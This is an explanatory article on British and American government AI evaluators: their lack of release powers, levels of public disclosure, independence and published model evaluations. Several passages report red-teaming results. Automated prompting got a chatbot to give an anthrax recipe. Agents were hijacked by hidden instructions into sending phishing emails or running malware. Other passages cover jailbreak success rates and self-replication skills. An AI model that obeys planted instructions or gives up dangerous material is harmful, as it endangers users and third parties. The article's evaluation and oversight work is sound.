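# Government AI model evaluators and release decisions: neutrality, disclosure and accountability

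## Who tests a model, who decides on its release, and what a tester can say

Government AI model evaluators are state bodies that test advanced AI models for weak safeguards and for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or knowledge useful for biological weapons. Britain and the United States announced the first of them in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counts seven jurisdictions with something similar by October 2024. The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American one is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute before 2025. Both test some models before public release. Neither can approve or block a release, and both usually decline to say in public whether a developer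 should go ahead.

### From training to release

A developer builds a large AI model in two broad stages. In the first, which can last months, the model learns to predict text, code and images from a vast number of examples. In the second, further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses certain requests. The developer then adds other safeguards around the model, such as filters that scan questions and answers for dangerous material, checks on who holds an account, and monitoring for misuse. Company staff test the model throughout, and outside firms may test it too. A government evaluator usually tests a near-final version days or weeks before the launch, and may test the model again afterward.

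A company can keep a model for its own staff, give it to a few trusted customers or open it to anyone with an account. With any of these options, it can still tighten the safeguards or switch the model off. It can also publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can then run the model on their own machines and remove its refusals, and the company can't withdraw it. Under the American scheme that President Trump ordered in June 2026, the government can test a model before any outside customer gets it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lets developers voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they pass a model to "other trusted partners".

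The company's executives make the final decision on whether to release a model. Trump's order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance. Six companies have since promised the White House more internal checking, but their accord is voluntary and leaves release decisions with them. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), lists controls during training and deployment and an internal team to check that the controls work. The companies agreed to set up that team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

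### What the tests measure

Capability tests measure what a model can do. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described four kinds in a paper on its methods. Automated question sets test a model's knowledge broadly but not deeply. In red-teaming, experts probe the model by hand. Uplift studies compare how much people can accomplish with the model and with existing tools such as web search. Agent tests let the model plan and act over many steps, using a browser or other software.

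Safeguard tests measure how much effort it takes to get past a model's refusals and filters. Reporters from The New York Times watched one at AISI in 2026. Four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. AISI passes such results to the companies, which try to fix the weaknesses and report back.

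A model's safeguards can interfere with tests of its capabilities. If a model refuses to attack a simulated network, the tester learns that it refuses but not how well it could have carried out the attack. Testers therefore often want a version with its safeguards switched off. Developers "frequently" supply one to CAISI, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Testing this version shows what someone could do with the model after stealing it or defeating its safeguards, which is more than an ordinary customer could do. An attacker with better tools or more patience than the testers may get still more out of the same model.

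### Six levels of public statement

After the tests, an evaluator can share all its findings with the developer and publish none of them. It can also say more in public, in steps that require more knowledge and, for the last few, more power. To compare these steps, suppose a government evaluator receives a model called Larch three weeks before launch, with the safeguards off, and tests whether it can break into a simulated company network. Larch succeeds in 4 of 10 attempts. The model and all the numbers about it, here and below, are invented.

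An evaluator can choose to say nothing about its tests. This requires no knowledge or power, but the public then cannot tell whether a result was alarming or reassuring, or whether the model was tested at all. CAISI came close to this in May 2026, when NIST announced that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models still unreleased, and gave only the total.

The evaluator can also disclose that it had access, by saying "We tested Larch before its release." To say this, it needs to know only that the test took place, and its access agreement (the voluntary arrangement under which the developer gives it access) must not forbid the disclosure. The statement is accurate, but a customer may well mistake it for a seal of approval, even though it would be equally true if Larch had succeeded in all ten attempts.

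A finding is a public statement of what happened in a test, such as "With its safeguards off, Larch completed the simulated attack in 4 of 10 attempts." To defend it, the evaluator must know the test conditions, including the tools Larch had, the time limit and any human help, and how far chance could have moved the score. With only ten attempts, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval (Wilson's method) for Larch's true success rate runs from about 17 to 69 per cent. The evaluator also needs the power to publish the finding, even when the developer or a minister would prefer otherwise.

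Evaluators can also publish findings without naming the models they tested. In May 2024 AISI released test results but declined to say which companies' models it had tested, as Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported. Readers learned something about the state of the technology but could not use the results to choose between products. They also could not fully check the results, because AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential to stop anyone from gaming the tests.

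At the fourth level, the evaluator compares the finding with a danger threshold. If the threshold for a "high-risk" model were a success rate of 30 per cent, the statement would be "Larch has crossed the high-risk threshold." Someone with the authority to set the threshold must have done so before the test, with a reason for thinking that real danger begins about there. The evaluator also needs better evidence than for the finding alone. A model with a true success rate of 20 per cent would still succeed in four or more of ten attempts about 12 per cent of the time. With 40 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would narrow to between 31 and 50 per cent, and its lower end would be just above the threshold.

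The United States has a threshold of this kind. Under Trump's order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities. If the agency announced that a model had crossed the threshold, the public would therefore not know where the threshold was. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework for voluntary testing was also still unpublished on 10 September 2026, a month after officials had finalised it.

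A release verdict goes further, such as "The developer should not release Larch" or "Larch is safe enough to release." A newspaper columnist can give one without statutory authority, but an official body needs a mandate to speak for the state on the question. It also needs facts that its tests have not supplied. The AI Security Institute has written that the science is "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. For these bodies, neutrality means giving no public verdict on release. A neutral body can still publish every finding. Whether neutrality is wise is disputed.

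Only the last level binds the developer: "The developer may not release Larch until it has fixed the following faults." To impose such a condition, the evaluator needs a law that lets it demand models and documents, sets deadlines and punishes those who ignore it. It also needs reasons that would survive a challenge in court. The American AI Security Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in November 2026, gives an idea of how this could work. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA their models, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days for its review and could take another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The state would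 then bear the consequences of delay, so an understaffed evaluator would in effect approve models by default.

### Why a finding does not settle the verdict

It is tempting to read "4 of 10" as a verdict in itself. Two different launches of Larch show why it cannot be one.

In the first launch, the developer offers Larch only to 40 firms that defend hospitals and power grids. With the launch filters on, the model completes the attack in none of ten attempts, and skilled testers need 50 hours to get round the filters. A rival model that anyone can download already succeeds in four of ten. Withholding Larch would take a tool away from defenders and deny attackers very little. In the second launch, the developer publishes Larch's weights, users can remove its refusals in an afternoon, and the best rival on the market has never completed the attack. This release would give a new ability to anyone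 who wanted it. It is therefore sensible to release Larch in the first case and withhold it in the second, even though the finding is the same in both.

The decision to release a model depends on its safeguards at release, who gets access, its benefits, and what rival models already offer. An evaluator can measure some of these. It can test the safeguards, though the results apply at launch only if the developer does not change the filters after the test. It can also run the same attack on rival models. Comparisons with older tools help too, because a capability that looks alarming in isolation may add little to what users can already find through a web search. In its early work on misuse, the AI Safety Institute found that chatbots and web search gave users broadly the same level of information in many instances, though chatbots could sometimes help a user work through difficulties in a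 way that a search engine could not.

The customer list and the benefits are harder to establish. The developer knows its plans for access and can change them quickly. The benefits are spread over hospitals, software firms and millions of private users, and simulated attacks don't measure them. Even with all four facts, someone has to decide how much risk of a serious attack to accept for how much benefit. That judgement is more political than technical, and security researchers have no special claim to make it.

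The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute, argued in *Safety first?* in May 2024 that AISI's approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems are safe. It wanted AISI to work with sectoral regulators to test systems in the settings where people use them, and to have statutory powers instead of relying on voluntary access. These changes would give AISI more of the information it lacks. It is not altogether clear how much AISI can already see. On its website, it has advertised close collaborations with companies that give it "privileged access" to their development approaches and let it support their safety decisions. But The New York Times reported in 2026 that AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train their leading models.

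### Independence from developers and from ministers

In its 2024 paper, AISI described itself as "an independent evaluator" and as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both descriptions can be true only if "independent" means independent of the companies whose models it tests.

Independence from developers means that a company cannot choose the tests, shape the findings or stop their publication. Public money helps because a state body does not depend on the companies' fees. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* pointed out in November 2026 that developers can limit the access of the private firms that evaluate their models, or stop using them altogether. A state body still needs developers' consent to see an unreleased model, unless the law gives it a right of access, and it recruits from the same small pool of staff as they do. Araujo and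 colleagues noted the criticism that close relations with industry, even if productive, might affect the institutes' impartiality. Personal holdings are easier to deal with. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair and an early investor in the developer Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined.

Independence from ministers means having the same freedom from the government of the day. An evaluator inside a department may produce results that embarrass a minister who is seeking AI investment, or that suit one who wants a reason to act. Testing and advisory posts can also overlap. In September 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security advisor to the government's AI Taskforce. This is not evidence of interference, but it gives one person a role in both testing models and advising politicians.

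The American case is more worrying, though some of the evidence comes from anonymous sources. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff of CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also stopped publishing its research. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry. If so, losing its independence from the White House would also mean losing its independence from the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

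Neither kind of independence guarantees accountability, the duty to explain one's work to people who can respond. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in dividing accountability into three parts: others can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand reasons for it, and that body can impose consequences. Rost rates American regulation of AI medical devices as strong on all three. The regulator publishes summaries of its decisions, holds public advisory meetings and can order recalls. The ratings are one author's judgement, but the contrast with AI evaluators is clear. Britain founded its institute in the belief that governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations", according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. If an evaluator keeps its findings private, parliament and the public have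 little to question, however free the evaluator is from outside pressure.

The table gives the formal position of the main bodies. For China, it lists the internet regulator because the Chinese AI Safety Network had relatively little government involvement when Araujo and colleagues examined it in 2024, although some writers have treated the network as AISI's equivalent.

| Body | Parent body | Source of access to models | Power over release |
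|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Voluntary agreements with developers | None |
| CAISI (United States) | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department | Voluntary agreements with developers | None |
| AI Office (European Union) | European Commission | EU AI Act | Legal powers as a regulator |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Communist Party's central cyberspace commission | Rules on public generative AI services | Can withhold the registration that many public services need |

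## Britain's rule of testing without approving, 2023 to early 2026

Before AISI published any test results, the British government had decided that it would neither approve nor reject models. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the institute on 2 November 2023, the last day of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had announced that April and backed with £100 million. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government promised tests before and after release, so that developers would not be "marking their own homework" on safety.

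The UK government set up AISI through a command paper, a policy document that ministers present to Parliament. The government wrote that the institute was "not a regulator" and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions", and that its evaluations would not aim to declare any system safe. In a definition at the end of the paper, it added that an evaluation is not "a pass/fail test" and sets no conditions for deployment.

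The paper left developers responsible for safety testing and fixing faults. AISI would check their work from outside and give the government early warning of the worst risks. It needed access to the models to do this, but could only request it. The leading companies had pledged to give the Taskforce "priority access" to their models, and the government said it would seek the same for AISI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all welcomed AISI in the launch announcement, though they might have been less welcoming to a body that could block their products.

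The government also gave a scientific reason for testing without approving, which was that evaluations might not find the limits of what a model can do or show that its safeguards work. It argued that only governments could test for some dangers to national security, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. That is a good reason to have a state evaluator, but it also makes some of the evaluator's most important results hard to publish. The paper promised only to share findings "appropriately" with officials, companies, foreign partners and the public.

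### The evaluation paper of February 2024

Three months later, the AI Safety Institute restated the rule more defensively in its methods paper. It said it gave developers feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy" and was "ultimately not responsible for release decisions". It called itself "a secondary check" on top of the companies' own testing.

AISI promised to publish only "a select portion" of its results, withholding anything commercially confidential, sensitive or related to national security. Those three categories could cover almost any result a company or minister might want to keep private. AISI also lacked the capacity to test every released model, so it chose models by their likely risk, based on factors such as the computing power used to train them and how widely developers planned to make them available.

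The paper did include some early results. Working with the British firm Faculty AI, AISI found that users could break one language model's safeguards immediately with basic prompts. More sophisticated methods took a couple of hours and were within reach of fairly unskilled attackers. AISI also put 101 microbiology questions to a series of models, and accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2021 and 2023. AISI did not name the models in either case.

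Later in 2024, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explained why its staff were wary of certifying anything. Users can bring out new abilities in a model by rewording prompts, training it further or connecting it to other software, and the staff did not claim to have found the most a determined attacker could achieve. Time was also short. A round of automated tests took one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report. Work with outside experts or human volunteers could take several weeks more, which a developer in a hurry to launch might not allow.

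This is a convincing reason for not calling a model safe, because testers who fail to get a dangerous answer may not have tried hard enough. It is a weaker reason for never advising against a release. A successful attack shows that the model can give a dangerous answer. That alone would not settle whether to release it, but uncertainty about what else the model can do would be a reason for more caution. Britain's rule against advising against a release therefore depends on AISI's mandate. An official body that gives such advice takes on some responsibility for the decision, and the government had told AISI to take none.

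AISI considered doing more than reporting findings. In the same article, its staff said they had begun to identify capability thresholds that should trigger action to reduce the risk. They hoped eventually to define in advance which test results would cross each threshold. A public system like this would have brought AISI closer to judging releases, since anyone could have checked a developer's launch against the agreed thresholds.

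### The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) reported that it had begun testing models before release by early 2024. It published its first technical results that May, with its *Fourth progress report*, and they concerned models that were already public. In November, it published its first detailed account of tests on a named model that it had seen before launch.

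The model was an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* disclosed that the British and American institutes had tested it jointly. On 19 November, four weeks after the release, the institutes published an overview, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and a much longer technical report on their methods and findings (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). US AISI included the instructions for the automated grader it used in its safeguard tests. The institutes disclosed far more about their methods than UK AISI had promised in February.

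The US and UK institutes' first "joint" testing consisted of "separate but complementary tests" on biology, cyberattacks, software development and safeguards, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). For biology, they published only the American results, probably because of AISI's restriction on national security material.

The Center for AI Policy, an American policy organisation, soon judged the biology and safeguard results more harshly. Its *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* called them "significant shortcomings" that raised alarming questions about the state of AI safety. The group was particularly struck by what the model could do in biology with specialist research software. It was free to draw that conclusion because it didn't risk losing access to models and wasn't bound by an official mandate. But it was campaigning for stronger policy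 and had singled out two of the four areas tested. There was still no official view of what the results meant for the release.

The second joint report, in December 2024, covered "a version" of OpenAI's o1. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested its abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. Each institute again ran its own tests, and they worked together on the methods and on interpreting the results. The report did not cover safeguards, so it did not show how easily a customer could misuse those abilities. The results applied to the product on sale only as far as it matched the version tested.

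In both cases the institutes gave their findings to the developer before release, so Anthropic and OpenAI could use them to decide whether to launch and what to fix. The public did not see the Claude results until a month after release, too late to question the launch in advance. Four weeks is not long for a technical report of more than 40 pages, and the delay alone is not evidence of interference. To publish on launch day, AISI would have needed earlier access or a shorter report.

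In November 2024, AISI's director, Oliver Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that AISI would "never endorse the safety of a particular AI model". They counted 16 models tested in the first year, which was far more than the institute had discussed by name. They said they could not release all the results because many contained sensitive material. They wrote that the evaluations gave governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene".

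### The Frontier AI Trends Report

A year later AISI published its broadest set of findings, in a form that told readers much less about individual models. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) drew on two years of research on more than 30 systems. It appeared in December 2025 and showed rapid progress in nearly everything the institute measured:

| What AISI tested | Earlier result | Later result |
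|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Just over 10 per cent, early 2024 | About 50 per cent, 2025 |
| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5 per cent, late 2023 | Over 40 per cent, mid-2025 |
| Length of cyber task that models can complete unaided | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
| Success on tests of skills for self-replication | 5 per cent, 2023 | 60 per cent, 2025 |

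In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete expert-level cyber tasks, which typically require more than ten years' experience. AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. It had no evidence of models spontaneously attempting self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers.

AISI mostly pooled its results. It usually ran each task ten times per model, plotted the scores by the model's release date and drew a line through the best score so far. AISI wrote that its report was meant to show broad trends, not to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". It also withheld the details of its most dangerous tasks. Ministers said in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AISI's report was "not intended to make policy recommendations" and did not assess the real-world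 risks of AI today.

Pooling has several advantages. Some safeguards were much weaker than others, so attackers could have used a league table to choose which model to try first. The table might also have been unfair, because AISI does not use every method in every field, and a model that faced a more determined team would look worse. A company embarrassed by a score published under its name can also refuse AISI access to its next model, and AISI has no power to compel it. The pooled trend may be more useful than any single score to a minister who wants to know how fast the technology is moving.

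A customer, or an MP with questions about a particular launch, learns much less. AISI reported, for example, that of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak (get round its safeguards) as the other. The government's press release called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. In the report's summary, AISI limited the comparison to certain kinds of malicious request and did not name the models, so a reader cannot check whether one company had improved its own product or a careful company was being compared with a careless one. These two possibilities have very different implications for whether voluntary testing works.

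Averaging models' scores can conceal as much as omitting their names. Two models that succeed at 90 and 10 per cent of tasks have the same average as two that each succeed at half. A line through the best scores leaves out the weaker models. A well-informed reader may be able to use release dates to guess which famous models some points on the charts represent.

Because the report pooled its results, it also could not show what AISI's advice had achieved in any particular case. The government said the institute was helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems came into wide use. To check this, an outsider would need to know which faults AISI had found in a model, which the company had fixed and which remained at launch.

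### No "running commentary"

On 14 January 2026 the government declined to disclose which models AISI had been able to test. An MP had noted that Google DeepMind gave the institute access to its Gemini 3 model before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested", or on which models it can access. He cited "commercial and security sensitivities" and added that AISI aims to publish results where these allow.

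He used the phrase again on 10 February in *Grok* (Narayan, 2026), when he declined to tell an MP whether AISI had assessed xAI's chatbot for harms before its launch. Another MP then asked what information the department held about AISI's assessment of Grok, and he gave much the same reply on 5 March in a second answer, also headed *Grok* (Narayan, 2026).

Before a launch, there is a clear commercial reason not to confirm a test, since doing so could reveal an unannounced product. It is harder to see what the government protects by refusing once the model is on sale. A yes or no would give an attacker almost nothing, and AISI had named Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. The better argument for refusing is that if ministers confirmed some tests but not others, people would start to read meaning into each refusal.

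But companies can still disclose the tests, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they will be more willing to do so when it makes them look responsible. If the government stays silent, developers largely decide which government tests the public hears about. MPs cannot find out whether AISI missed an important model, a failure that Parliament ought to be able to question.

### An institute without a statute

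AISI's caution also reflects its legal position. It is a unit inside a government department, has no statute of its own, and cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, answer questions or delay a launch. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung welcomed the government's plan to put AISI on a statutory footing. They called this critical to giving it "the power and independence" it needed.

By the following summer, ministers sounded less committed. An MP asked whether the government would make pre-deployment testing compulsory. In her answer of 8 July, *Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2025), the minister Feryal Clark promised AI legislation but did not commit to compulsory tests. Ten days later, an MP asked about statutory powers for AISI. In *AI Security Institute* (Clark, 2025), she replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use", and did not mention powers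 for the institute.

On 28 October two more ministers gave similar answers. Asked about the effect of compulsory testing on public risk, Narayan said in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025) that AISI tested models in "voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested more than 30. When Baroness Lloyd was asked in the House of Lords whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions, her reply, *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd, 2025), again pointed to existing regulators and to laws on data protection, competition and equality.

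Regulation at the point of use means that the state regulates how people use AI in a particular field, such as medicine or banking, instead of licensing the underlying model. This works reasonably well when a hospital buys a faulty diagnostic tool, but less well when the release itself is the danger, because a model that can help build a weapon becomes available to everyone at once. In January 2026 an MP asked the government what ministers could do to delay or prohibit a model's release if AISI judged that it posed a serious risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

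*Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) mentions the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, legislation that protects against chemical and biological incidents, and AISI's partnership with the companies. It does not identify any power to stop a public release. Judging by that answer, AISI could warn the government early about a dangerous launch, and the government would then have to persuade the company to wait.

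Ministers can also redirect AISI more easily because it has no statute. At its launch in 2023, the government listed bias and misinformation among the harms that AISI would explore. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it in February 2025 and changed its priorities. In a letter to the chair of the Commons technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He had told it to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and had set up a team on criminal misuse. The narrower focus may well be sensible for a small body with rare expertise in security, but a minister could impose it without asking Parliament to change a law.

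AISI has since changed departments in the same way. On 22 July 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that AISI would move from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, and that the old department's other functions would go elsewhere. According to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, ordered the change on his first day in office. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. By September the Cabinet Office was announcing AISI's senior appointments, which suggests the transfer had taken effect, at least in practice.

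The Cabinet Office also took charge of AI strategy and of the civil service's adoption of AI, so AISI still shares a department with officials whose job is to promote the technology. The move did not change AISI's powers. In October 2026, after a dispute over British access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that AISI still relied on voluntary agreements. Ministers had not ruled out a statute, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In a speech that month, reported in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Narayan told developers "do not release the system" if they could not adequately control its risks, but he had no law with which to enforce this.

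## The US centre: private tests of American models, published reports on Chinese ones

The US AI Safety Institute published its two joint reports with Britain in the last months of the Biden administration. Under President Trump it got a new name and a new brief, and it has since told the public much more about Chinese models than about American ones. Between September 2025 and July 2026 it published at least five evaluations of Chinese models, naming each model and giving its scores. It was testing American models throughout, but those reports used the American scores as a comparison for the Chinese ones.

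### A new name and a new brief

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that he would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. CAISI would keep much of the institute's work, including signing voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security. Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

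The larger change was the attention to foreign competition. Lutnick asked CAISI to compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign AI, and look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' models. He also asked it to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That task can conflict with testing American models, because a harsh public finding about an American product could give a foreign regulator a reason to restrict it.

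In an opinion piece a month later, Carvao (2025) interpreted the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. The list of tasks suggests that he overstated the change in what CAISI tests for, since AI safety researchers have long worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. He was more accurate about public accountability.

According to NIST, Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs the centre to research frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. NIST's account of the plan includes no instruction to publish evaluations of American models. The imbalance in CAISI's reports therefore stems at least partly from a White House order, and CAISI's scientists may have had little say in it.

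### What the access agreements cover

The centre's right to see unreleased American models comes from agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) presented the new agreements as part of a wider shift towards AI safety by an administration that had at first reduced the government's role in it.

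The agreements cover joint research and tests before and after release. NIST says they also support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", and allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, regularly gives feedback. Many officials can therefore see unpublished findings about unreleased American models.

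NIST's announcement summarises the agreements but does not include their texts. It does not say who chooses the tests, whether a developer can object to publication, or what happens if a company withdraws. These terms are important for independence, and without them an outsider cannot tell whether CAISI says nothing about a model because of a promise to the developer, an official's order or its own choice.

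CAISI has published few of its evaluations. In May 2026, NIST said CAISI had done more than 40. At that point the public could read at least two reports on American models, both from 2024, and three on Chinese ones. If the total includes all five, CAISI had published about one evaluation in eight. But the total may exclude the Chinese models, because NIST gave it while describing work under the agreements, which the Chinese developers had not signed. In that case, the share was about one in twenty.

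### The reports on Chinese models

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a report on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models had spread quickly since January. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring rule. Some were public, and CAISI had built the private ones with universities and other agencies.

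NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. CAISI also judged DeepSeek worse value, because one American model achieved similar results for 35 per cent less on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified that model as GPT-5-mini.

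CAISI's security tests covered "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or ran malware. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

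Lutnick went well beyond the scores in NIST's announcement, saying "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) repeated the phrase "adversary AI" for the Chinese models. DeepSeek had already released the models, so neither statement was a release verdict, but a company choosing between suppliers would easily recognise the advice to avoid foreign AI.

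The later reports were calmer in tone, and each had something good to say about the Chinese model.

| Date on the report | Chinese model | Main conclusion | A result in the model's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | The best Chinese model at its release, behind leading American ones | Highest score on one maths test: 93.1 per cent, against 91.8 for GPT-5 |
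| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the American frontier | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks |
| 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | No publicly available hijacking attack worked on it |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Well below the leading American models at cyberattacks | Completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts |

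CAISI measured censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking in several languages. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reported that the model agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7 per cent in English. Few people were using the model, which had a tenth as many downloads a month after launch as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same point.

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI expressed the gap between the two countries as a single number. It used item response theory, a method from school examinations that assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty and rises as ability exceeds difficulty. CAISI fitted these values to the test results and converted ability to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies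 the odds of success by ten.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) scored V4's overall ability at 800 and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that GPT-5.5 would solve half the time, V4 would be expected to succeed about 7 per cent of the time. V4 was closest in overall ability to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 had looked about as good as American models that were only two months old.

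CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called the model's safeguards and security "mixed". The model refused most of a set of openly malicious cyber requests, even with a public jailbreak. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI added that anyone running an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) can get round its refusals.

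CAISI tested Kimi K3 with Britain's AISI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the most capable American models step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, which is the most serious outcome. The leading American models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

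The institutes warned that the simulated network had no active defenders and included a deliberate route for the attacker. They concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended systems once someone had given it access. Lutnick presented the result as further proof of American leadership.

### How far outsiders can check the numbers

Because the Chinese developers publish their weights, anyone with enough hardware can repeat much of CAISI's testing of their models. CAISI reports its settings, the chips it used and its limits on computation. It also reproduced some of the developers' own scores to check that it had set the models up properly. It used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, which suggests that it tried to test the model fairly, because GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without the prompt.

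The American half of the comparison is much harder to repeat. CAISI ran several American models with the filters around them switched off, and customers cannot buy those versions. Outsiders also cannot run PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language. V4 scored 44 per cent on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

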